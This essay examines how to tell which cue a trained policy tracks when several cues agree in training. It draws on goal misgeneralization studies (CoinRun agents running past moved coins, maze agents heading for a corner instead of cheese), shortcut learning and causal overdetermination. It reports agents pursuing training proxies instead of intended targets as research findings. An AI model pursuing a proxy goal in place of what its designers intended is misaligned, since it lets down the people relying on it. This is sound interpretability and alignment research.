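# Redundant encodings and causal overdetermination: which cue does a trained policy track?

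## What does it mean to ask which cue a trained policy tracks?

In machine learning, a policy is the function a trained system uses to turn observations into actions. The system's designers usually want the policy to respond to a particular feature of the situation, called the target, such as the pedestrian in front of a car or the coin in a video game. If another feature, called a proxy, always accompanied the target during training, a policy that responds to the proxy earns the same reward. A cue is any feature, target or proxy, that the policy could respond to.

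The obvious way to find out which cue a policy tracks is to change one cue, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the action changes. If it does, the action counterfactually depends on that cue. This test works well for a policy that responds to a single cue, but it fails for a policy that responds to two cues when either is enough. If the policy can use either the target or a proxy, it still takes the right action when only one of them is removed. Someone who looked at each test separately would conclude that neither cue matters, even though the policy responds to nothing else. Philosophers of causation have argued about the same problem since the 1970s, in cases where an effect had two causes and either would have been enough.

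### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a platform game called CoinRun, an experiment that several later groups have rerun. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. A generator produced 100,000 different training levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

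After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This suggests that the policy tracked a proxy, the end of the level, rather than the target, the coin.

Moving the coin separates the two cues less cleanly than it seems to. As long as the coin lies somewhere ahead, running right leads to both the coin and the end of the level, so the cues conflict only when the agent is about to pass the coin or has already passed it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and found that it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that cycled at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, and the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference. A single frame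 from their tests is more informative. The agent has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it with the coin in view behind it, so the cues conflict and the agent's action matches the end of the level. Even so, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

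"The end of the level" also turned out to be several cues. When the same group made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that the policy responded to the rightward direction and not to the wall. The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps steer training but does not choose actions. Its estimate was highest just to the left of the wall. So one training run had produced two different proxies in one network, and a researcher who had listed only "coin" and "end of level" as candidate cues would have missed the difference.

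Breaking the agreement between cues during training helps a good deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for moved coins far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. But the amount of disagreement needed varies a lot between settings. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to call a search tool because a marker in the prompt had accompanied search calls in training. The habit was strong even when as many as 20% of the marked examples broke the pattern.

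### A cue, its encoding and its use

The word "tracks" conflates whether a cue is present, whether the network encodes it, and whether the network uses it. The coin is present in the level as a few yellow pixels on the screen. The network encodes the coin if the coin's location can be worked out from activity somewhere in the network, whether or not this affects what the agent does. The network uses the coin if the coin affects the agent's action through that activity. A pathway is a chain of internal computation that carries a cue's influence to the action.

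*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a small network that encodes a quantity without using that encoding. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The first unit holds i + j exactly on every input, but setting it to zero leaves the output at 9. The numbers i and j still affect the output through the unit that holds the full sum. A network can therefore use a cue without using every encoding of it, so "used" has to refer to a particular encoding at a particular place.

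The distinction between encoding and use matters because the easiest way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that the network encodes the property. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes that a network can use a property only if it is extractable, but an extractable property may go unused. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) tested use directly by erasing a property from a network's internal activity and measuring the change in behaviour. It found that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites this finding when it also distinguishes presence from use. Erasure can also mislead, by making information seem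 unused when it isn't. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that if a network holds two copies of the same information, an experimenter may alter the copy that the probe reads while the network keeps using the other, and wrongly conclude that the network does not use the information.

CoinRun agents supply cases of all this. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, took apart a network trained on an earlier version of the game and found, in the third of its five convolutional layers, a feature that they labelled "Coin". At one moment a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to lie next to a wall, set this feature off, and the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98%. So the network encoded coins, and the critic's output used the encoding. The published network, put into levels with the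 coin elsewhere, also ran past the coin to the end. (Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which muddies the comparison.)

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied another agent that ignored moved coins, and they think its internal state did not represent the coin at all. Their evidence comes from a second policy, trained to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. Given the raw image, this second policy called for the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. Given only the activity of the agent's next-to-last layer, it called for the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. This evidence is indirect, because the second policy might have failed to use a coin signal in that layer, and an earlier layer might hold one.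 Still, the two agents behave alike when someone moves the coin, and their behaviour alone would not reveal whether either encodes it.

Results from Hilton and colleagues also show the gap between a cue and any single encoding of it. They edited their network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, an obstacle in the game, by targeting the feature that seemed to detect them. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%. When they instead left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, deaths rose to 32.20%, so the network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

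### Four policies that fit the same training

We can state the problem exactly with two cues, X and Y, each with the value 0 or 1. In training they always agree, and the policy learns to output their shared value. If we write each state as (X,Y), only (0,0) and (1,1) occur in training.

A policy that outputs 0 or 1 must assign an action to each of the four possible states. Training fixes the action as 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1). Either action is possible in each of the conflicting states, (1,0) and (0,1), so exactly four policies fit the training data. The table lists them, along with the cues on which the action counterfactually depends in each training state. "Each cue" means that changing either cue alone changes the action.

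| Policy | Action at (1,0) | Action at (0,1) | At (1,1) the action depends on | At (0,0) the action depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | X only | X only |
| Y | 0 | 1 | Y only | Y only |
| X AND Y | 0 | 0 | each cue | neither cue |
| X OR Y | 1 | 1 | neither cue | each cue |

At (1,1), the OR policy outputs 1, and changing only X or only Y to 0 leaves the output at 1. At (0,0), changing either cue to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. With the AND policy, changing either cue alone changes the output at (1,1) but not at (0,0).

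So for these two policies, the question "does the action depend on X?" can be answered only for a particular state. A researcher who tested the OR policy only at (1,1) would report that neither cue matters, and one who tested it only at (0,0) would report that both do. Averaging over the training states doesn't solve this, because the average depends on how often each state came up. If nine in ten training states were (1,1), the OR policy would look redundant nine times in ten and the AND policy one time in ten. The problem isn't specific to OR, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout turns the OR policy into the AND policy.

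The CoinRun critic fits the table fairly well if X is a visible coin, Y is being at the end of the level, and output 1 is a high estimate from the critic. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, which matches row Y. If they had removed the coin only at the end of the level, the result would have fitted OR just as well.

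Real training runs can also land on different rows by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from another of Langosco's experiments, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A digital image has red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full strength in red and green and absent from blue. On a black background, the yellow line therefore appears in both the red and green channels, and an agent can find it through either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. They then offered each agent a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many showed no strong preference, which the researchers interpret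 as a sign of learning through both channels.

Those agents without a preference are the closest example here of an OR policy in a real network, though a choice between two objects cannot distinguish OR from, say, a sum of the two channels. An AND agent would have no target in such a maze and would probably wander, so we would see a loss of competence rather than a preference. Which cue has more influence also depends on the setting. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects of a fixed colour and shape. In their mazes, shape generally influenced where the agents went after training more than colour did.

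### Removing a cue and contradicting it

So far, "changing a cue" has meant giving it the opposite value. This is contrary substitution, which replaces a cue's value with one that indicates a different action. An experimenter can also blank a cue by removing it or giving it a neutral value. The four-policy table allows only contrary substitution, because 0 indicates action 0 and so isn't neutral. Likewise, if a cue is the presence of an object and the object's absence indicates a different action, only contrary substitution is possible.

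The two interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network. The best-known dispute is over whether image classifiers go by an object's shape or its surface texture. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues used contrary substitution, making pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another. Standard convolutional networks often named the texture's category, while people more often named the shape's. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead weakened one cue at a time. By that test a standard network, ResNet50, relies on shape, because it kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, which destroys local shape.

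Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that these results need not contradict each other. A conflict test shows which cue determines a network's answer when the cues indicate different categories, while suppression measures how much performance falls when some information is removed. They also fault the suppression result because smoothing and shuffling destroy different amounts of the information that distinguishes categories, so a bigger drop in accuracy may only mean that more of this information was lost. When they matched blurring and a shape distortion for this kind of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which again points to greater reliance on texture than on shape.

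Conflict tests have their own problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that one of the two cues is often much easier to recognise in the mixed picture, so a "preference" may reflect the picture rather than the network. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time.

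*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports the effects of both removing and reversing a cue in the same models, which had learned by reinforcement learning to rate image quality. During training, the prompt contained a planted cue, such as an arbitrary letter, that correlated with the human ratings. With the cue intact, these models agreed with human raters better than control models whose cue had been uninformative. With the cue reversed, they did worse than the controls. When the letter was removed, the model fell back to the level of its control. It could still use the image, so it lost only its advantage over the control, whereas reversal showed how far the cue could pull the ratings away from the image.

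### Why a conflict between two cues always reveals something

No policy in the four-policy table has "neither cue" in both of the last two columns. This also holds for values other than 0 and 1, and the proof is short.

Let π(x, y) be the action that the policy takes when X has value x and Y has value y, with everything else held fixed. Let v and w be two values that the cues shared in training, and suppose that they led to different actions, a = π(v, v) and b = π(w, w). In the conflicting state (v, w), the policy's action cannot equal both a and b.

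- If π(v, w) is not a, start from the training state (v, v) and change Y from v to w. The action changes, so it depended on Y in that state.
- If π(v, w) is not b, start from the training state (w, w) and change X from w to v. The action changes, so it depended on X in that state.

At least one of these must hold, so applying contrary substitution to both cues in every training state always reveals a dependence on at least one of the cues.

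For the OR policy, set v = 1 and w = 0. The action at (1,0) is 1, which matches the training action at (1,1) but not the one at (0,0). So the dependence must appear at (0,0) when X changes from 0 to 1, as the table shows.

The argument extends to stochastic policies. The distance between the policy's action probabilities in two states is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one set into the other. The distance from (v, v) to (v, w) plus the distance from (v, w) to (w, w) is at least the distance from (v, v) to (w, w). If the policy reliably takes different actions in the two training states, that last distance is 1, so at least one of the two substitutions must shift at least half of the probability. A policy that chose between those two actions with equal probability whenever the cues conflicted would shift exactly half for each cue.

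The guarantee holds only when there are exactly two cues and they really conflict. Otherwise, the redundancy can be complete. Even when the guarantee holds, the dependence may appear in only some training states, so an experimenter who tests a single state can miss it. The experimenter must also be able to set each cue independently without changing anything else, which is easy with a planted letter and hard with shape and texture.

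### Two ways to complete redundancy

Suppose two signs, X and Y, stand at a fork, each reading "left" or "right", and they always agreed in training. The policy goes where X points. If X is blank, it goes where Y points. If both are blank, it stands still.

When both signs read "left", the policy still goes left if either one is blanked, because it follows the other. The same holds for "right". Blanking one sign at a time therefore doesn't change the policy's action in any training state, so it can't distinguish the two signs. Contrary substitution, which changes one sign to the opposite direction, shows that X has priority. When both signs start at "left", changing X to "right" makes the policy go right, but changing Y to "right" leaves it going left.

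The proof fails for blanking because a blank sign does not point anywhere. The conflicting state (left, right) is one change away from each of two training states that require different actions, so the policy's action cannot match both. But the state with X reading "left" and Y blank can be reached by blanking one sign in only one training state, so the policy's action can match that one.

With three cues, a policy can depend on the cues even though changing any one of them in a training state never changes its action. Suppose X, Y and Z always agree in training, and the policy outputs whichever value at least two of them have. Changing X to 0 at (1,1,1) gives (0,1,1), where the majority is still 1. The same holds for Y and Z, and for changing any one cue at (0,0,0). Changing two cues together flips the action. Going from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) one cue at a time passes through two states where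 the cues disagree, such as (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), and the policy can switch actions between them. With two cues there is only one such state on the way, and it is one change from both training states, so a single change to at least one of them must alter the action.

For three cues, majority is the only policy of this kind. Three cues make eight states, and training fixes the output in two of them, so 2⁶ = 64 policies fit the training. For no single change to matter at (0,0,0), the policy must output 0 in all three states with one 1. For no single change to matter at (1,1,1), it must output 1 in all three states with two 1s. These two requirements fix the remaining six outputs. Majority is only one of the 64 policies, but we can't infer from that how often training would produce it. Most real situations also contain more than two cues that agree. CoinRun, for example, had at least the coin,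 the wall and the rightward direction.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers distinguish two situations in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause. In symmetric overdetermination, each cause operates and would have produced the effect alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of several assassins shooting a victim at the same moment. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a backup that would otherwise have produced it does not operate. For example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, who would otherwise have fired, sees this and holds back.

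In both cases, the death does not depend counterfactually on any one assassin, since the victim would have died anyway without that assassin. Yet most people say that the assassin who fired at the dictator killed him and the one who held back did not, while they are less sure what to say about the simultaneous shots. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory defined causation in terms of counterfactual dependence, thought cases like the simultaneous shots were too unclear to test a theory with.

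The same row of the four-policy table can describe either symmetric overdetermination or preemption. One program for the OR policy reads both cues and outputs the larger value. Another reads X, outputs 1 immediately if X is 1, and reads Y only if X is 0. At (1,1), the first program is a case of symmetric overdetermination, because both pathways run and either would have been enough. The second is a case of preemption, because the pathway from X produces the output and the pathway from Y never runs. The two programs give the same output in all four states, so one can't tell them apart by changing X and Y and watching the action. One would have to look inside and check whether the program had read Y.

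## Why would training build reliance on two cues at once?

When two cues always agree in training, every policy in the four-policy table fits the data equally well. Which policy the algorithm learns depends largely on how easily it can pick up each cue and on how the network's parameters combine to produce the output. Even a model with two weights, trained in the ordinary way, comes to rely on both cues.

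### Two copies of one signal

Suppose a model has to output a signal c, which is either +1 or −1. It receives two cues, x₁ = s₁c and x₂ = s₂c, where s₁ and s₂ are the cues' strengths, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes them in small steps in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.

When c is 1, cue i contributes vᵢ = wᵢsᵢ to the output, so the error is e = 1 − v₁ − v₂. With a small learning rate η, one step changes each weight by

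Δwᵢ = η sᵢ e.

The factor ηe is the same for both weights, so the weights stay in the ratio s₁ : s₂ throughout training. Each cue's contribution is its weight times its strength, so the contributions are in the ratio s₁² : s₂². Training stops when the contributions add up to 1, and cue i then contributes sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂²).

When the cues have strengths 2 and 1, the weights end at 0.4 and 0.2, so the contributions (weight times strength) are 0.8 and 0.2. Other weights would fit the data just as well, including (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), which each ignore one cue. Gradient descent from zero reaches the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares. Any loss that depends only on the output gives the same split, because it changes the two weights in the same 2:1 ratio.

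If a policy goes right when this output is positive, goes left when it is negative and stands still when it is zero, it behaves exactly like the signpost policy from the previous section. So ordinary training can produce that kind of hidden redundancy even in one of the simplest models. Blanking the weaker cue doesn't change the policy's action, but it reveals the redundancy by lowering the output from 1 to 0.8.

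### The same equation in animal learning

Psychologists have used almost the same equation since the 1970s to describe how animals learn that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as a shock. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, which *How common is a common error term?* sets out, each trial changes a cue's associative strength V by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome, λ is the amount of conditioning the outcome can support, and ΣV is the summed strength of all cues present. In the linear model, multiplying Δwᵢ by sᵢ gives Δvᵢ = η sᵢ²(1 − v₁ − v₂). The two equations match if α = sᵢ², β = η and λ = 1.

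*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that Rescorla and Wagner calculated a single error from the summed prediction of all the cues, instead of a separate error for each cue, so the cues compete. A cue of strength 1 would reach a contribution of 1 if trained alone, but it reaches only 0.2 when trained alongside a cue of strength 2. Psychologists call this overshadowing.

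The sum also explains blocking, which Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s. Kamin first taught animals that cue A predicted an outcome, then presented A together with a new cue, B, before the same outcome. Animals typically respond little to B afterwards, although *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that some researchers had difficulty replicating the effect in rats. In the model, A already predicts the outcome, so no error remains to drive learning about B.

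A weaker cue can therefore end up contributing more than a stronger one if its training starts earlier. If the weaker cue in our example trains alone until it contributes 1, the stronger cue contributes nothing when it is added. If the weaker cue has reached only 0.5, the remaining 0.5 is split 4 to 1 in favor of the stronger cue, and the weaker cue still ends ahead, at 0.6 to 0.4.

Brown and Young found both kinds of competition in their maze agents and modelled them with a method inspired by Rescorla's work. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises those values by the same rule as in the linear case. They fitted the model to 298 agents and estimated strengths of 8.88 for the cross shape and 4.52 for red, which play the role of s² here. By these estimates, and allowing for a small interaction between the two features, an agent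 trained from scratch to reach a red cross places about two-thirds of the value on the shape and one-third on the colour.

Agents that had already learned to reach one red object, and then trained on a red cross, valued the cross shape much less than agents trained only on the red cross. This resembles blocking. But a version of the model that ignored the order of training fitted the agents' choices almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of their behaviour.

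Similar competition can occur while a network reads a single input. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) studied linear transformers, which update a running memory as they read. Blocking still occurred after training. Overshadowing appeared with every memory rule tested, roughly in the ratio of the cues' saliences, but not with softmax attention, which standard language models use.

### Why some models almost ignore the weaker cue

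In a network with several layers, a cue's influence is a product of weights, and this changes how the cues compete. The simplest example replaces each weight with the square of a parameter, so that the output is u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂. One step of gradient descent now changes each parameter by

Δuᵢ = 2η uᵢ sᵢ e.

Each parameter changes in proportion to its current size, so its growth compounds, and the rate is twice as high for the cue of strength 2. If the weaker cue's effective weight has grown by a factor of g, the stronger cue's has grown by a factor of g².

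Suppose both parameters start at 0.01, so both effective weights start at 0.0001. Training stops when 2 × 0.0001g² + 0.0001g = 1, which gives g ≈ 70. The weaker cue then contributes 0.007 and the stronger cue 0.993, a split of about 99 to 1, compared with 80 to 20 in the linear model.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a version in which each effective weight is the difference between two squares. Both parameters start at the same value, so the output starts at zero however large that value is. Applied to cues of strength 2 and 1, their model gives these shares:

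| Starting value of the parameters | Stronger cue | Weaker cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.93% | 0.07% |

Parameters that start large need to change only slightly to fit the data, so their growth rates stay nearly constant and the model behaves like the linear one. Parameters that start small have to grow many times over, so the stronger cue's weight has time to grow much larger than the weaker cue's. Woodworth and colleagues proved that very large starting values lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared effective weights, and very small ones to the solution with the smallest sum of their absolute values. In our example, very large starting values give (0.4, 0.2) and very small ones give (0.5, 0), which drops the weaker cue.

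In general, though, getting very close to the second solution can require exponentially small starting values, so many models of this kind should keep some reliance on the weaker cue. But deeper versions of the model move towards the second solution sooner. Woodworth and colleagues also found qualitatively similar behaviour in deep nonlinear networks.

Near-exclusive reliance also requires a clear difference in strength. With strengths of 1.1 and 1, the linear model gives the cues shares of 55% and 45%, and the squared model started at 0.01 gives them 71% and 29%. If the strengths are equal, both cues grow by the same factor, so their starting values determine the split. A cue whose parameter starts five times larger ends with 25 times the share. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) reports a related effect, in which one unit of a small network emerged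 first because it started five times larger. Dependence on starting values could explain why the maze agents that could find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel differed so much between random seeds.

### Easy cues and hard cues

Real cues differ in kind as well as strength, and several experiments have measured which ones a network picks up. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of shapes with various colours and textures. In some training sets, two of the three features agreed perfectly, so a classifier could use either. After training, a probe could recover colour much better than shape when those two agreed, and shape much better than texture when those two agreed. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to recover than before training. The order of preference matched how well a probe could recover each feature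 from the untrained network.

Those results are about what the networks encoded. Hermann and Lampinen also tested which feature a network relied on, using a simpler network with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which required a nonlinear calculation. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the correct label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

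Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these pictures perfectly. Their performance didn't change when the researchers replaced the photographs at random, but it fell to chance when they replaced the digits. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were also a usable cue.

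This evidence is stronger than accuracy alone, which can miss a weaker cue's influence. In the 80/20 linear model, randomly reversing the weaker cue would move the output between 0.6 and 1 without changing the answer. In Shah and colleagues' networks, the distribution of outputs hardly changed, so the photographs contributed little, if anything. In another of their datasets, networks relied entirely on a simple feature with 95% predictive power and ignored complex ones with 100%, which lowered their accuracy on new data by about five percentage points.

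*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, that example produces almost no gradient, so the network has little pressure to learn the others. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that strengthening the stronger of two coupled features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The linear model has this property too, since s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²) falls as s₁ rises.

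Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier work had often conflated. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. They varied availability by scaling one feature's size in the input. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias toward the more available feature. An image network likewise relied more on whichever of two objects covered more pixels.

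They also found that linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the 80/20 split. The likely reason is that their features were imperfect and sometimes disagreed. When two cues make partly independent errors, one combination of them is the most accurate, and a linear model can find it whatever the cues' sizes. In their matched condition, the best combination is right about 92% of the time, compared with 90% for either feature alone, so training for accuracy favours using both. When the cues are perfect copies, no combination is more accurate than either cue alone, so the split depends on the path training takes.

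### Cues that a network learned but underused

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained two networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures with water or land backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 73.8% when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and 38.4% when it matched in all of them. But when the researchers put the birds on plain grey, the same two networks scored 93.7% and 94%.

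So even the second network, which had never seen a mismatched background in this training, could classify the birds when no background was shown. The researchers also found that a network's output scores for a whole picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which is how the linear model combines cues.

They then retrained only the network's last layer, using pictures in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The earlier layers evidently already encoded the birds well, and the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

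Kirichenko and colleagues also reran a version of Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures. When the digit always matched the label, the network scored 0% on the worst combination, as Shah and colleagues' results would predict. But when the lower half of the picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could identify it with high accuracy. The new layer was less accurate when the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit always matched the label. The two groups' results are compatible because a network can encode a cue that has almost no effect on its answers. Earlier training on a large collection of photographs may also have contributed to the results on birds, by making birds easier to recognise from the start.

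### When to expect redundancy

Both derivations predict that a network will divide its reliance between two cues more when they are about equally easy to use, and recent experiments broadly support this. *MiMu* (2025) reports that image models relied heavily on backgrounds and less on watermarks. When several such shortcuts were present, performance was often between the levels for single shortcuts, as it might be if the models divided their reliance among them.

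The amount of data can also move a network from one cue to another. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A complicated cue takes longer to describe, so it is worth using only with enough examples. This theory predicts an abrupt switch between cues at certain dataset sizes. Real networks switched at those sizes, but gradually, so a network near the switching point relies on both cues.

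Training examples in which one cue is missing should favour redundancy even more. If a driver-assistance policy sometimes sees only a traffic light and sometimes only the brake lights of the car ahead, it has to respond fully to each. A model that adds up its cues can't do this without responding too strongly when both are present. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an effect called overexpectation, in which animals learn two cues separately and then receive both together with the usual reward. The combined prediction is too high, so the response to each cue weakens. A nonlinear network can avoid this conflict by learning an OR of the two cues.

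Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, may create a different kind of redundancy. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that dropout cut the number of features represented in small networks by up to half. It proposes that the networks spread each important feature over more units and dropped less essential features. If so, dropout could give a network several copies of one cue while removing its reliance on another.

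In reinforcement learning, a policy can keep relying on a proxy that rarely leads to mistakes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that if few training levels separate the proxy from the target, a policy that follows the proxy is close to optimal on average. The paper proposes training on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. These tend to be the levels where the proxy fails.

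When *Of Chains and Gains* reversed written descriptions of an image's source, the rank correlation between the model's quality ratings and people's fell from 0.881 to −0.027. Ratings based only on the reversed descriptions should have given a clearly negative correlation, so the image probably still affected the ratings. The starting model already responded to these descriptions before reinforcement learning, so some of its reliance on them came from earlier training.

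The evidence conflicts most over whether the cue a network learns first keeps its advantage. Blocking predicts that a network which already solves a task with one cue will learn little about a second. But *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that when texture was an unreliable cue early in training, networks relied on it less, and that later training with a reliable texture cue could quickly undo this. Blocking is complete only when the first cue leaves no error, so errors remaining after the first stage might have allowed the networks to learn to use texture.

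The speed of learning also does not always identify the cue that matters. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested bird pictures with more than one shortcut and found that a measure based on early learning could miss a shortcut that the network picked up later.

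## What redundancy has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have found two kinds of redundancy inside trained networks. In the first, one cue reaches the action through several pathways. Removing one pathway may change nothing, but the policy still tracks a single cue. In the second, two cues can each drive the action, so it is unclear which one the policy tracks. Most of the evidence is for the first kind, but the best-studied trained policy shows both.

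### A maze, a piece of cheese and a corner

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, also trained 15 networks to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, varying how far the cheese could be from the top-right corner. The agent sees the maze as a 64 × 64 pixel image and can move in four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 10. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and was trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

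During training, then, going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner were nearly the same thing. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the two routes split at a square they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the decision square or close to the corner.

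Either the cheese or the top-right corner can drive the maze network's actions. When the maze has no cheese, the network still moves up and to the right, though it often stops short of the corner. It often goes to the cheese even when the cheese is far from the corner. In a training maze, where both cues point the same way, hiding the cheese would probably change little of the route until the last few steps.

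How much the cheese's position varied in training also seems to matter. The two networks trained with cheese only in the corner square, or only in the top-right 2 × 2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares at all.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The activity about halfway through the network forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, looked at the grids, and found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese. This shows that the network encodes the cheese's location several times, but it doesn't show that the network uses those encodings.

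To test whether the agent uses these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they evidently carry something else as well. A broader test, covering every open square in 30 mazes, showed a smaller difference. Action probabilities shifted by 1.26% on average when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the shifts were 0.54% and 0.60%.

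The researchers then wrote false cheese locations into the network. Setting just one of that layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even when there was real cheese somewhere else.

To measure how far they could redirect the agent, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated the agent's typical probability per step of following the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they made a weaker edit to all 11. The relative difference grows with path length because the probabilities multiply. Over ten steps at a constant rate, 0.647 gives a 1.3% chance of staying on the direct path, and 0.695 gives 2.6%.

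Redirection worked less well the further the target lay from the path to the top-right corner. Real cheese placed on the target square also attracted the agent more strongly than either edit. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has further cheese-tracking pathways outside the 11 channels, although the edits may also poorly imitate the activity that real cheese produces.

These edits show that several channels carry the same cue and that editing one of them can be enough to move the route. Full redundancy would also require the other ten to keep the agent on course if that channel were missing, which the edits don't show.

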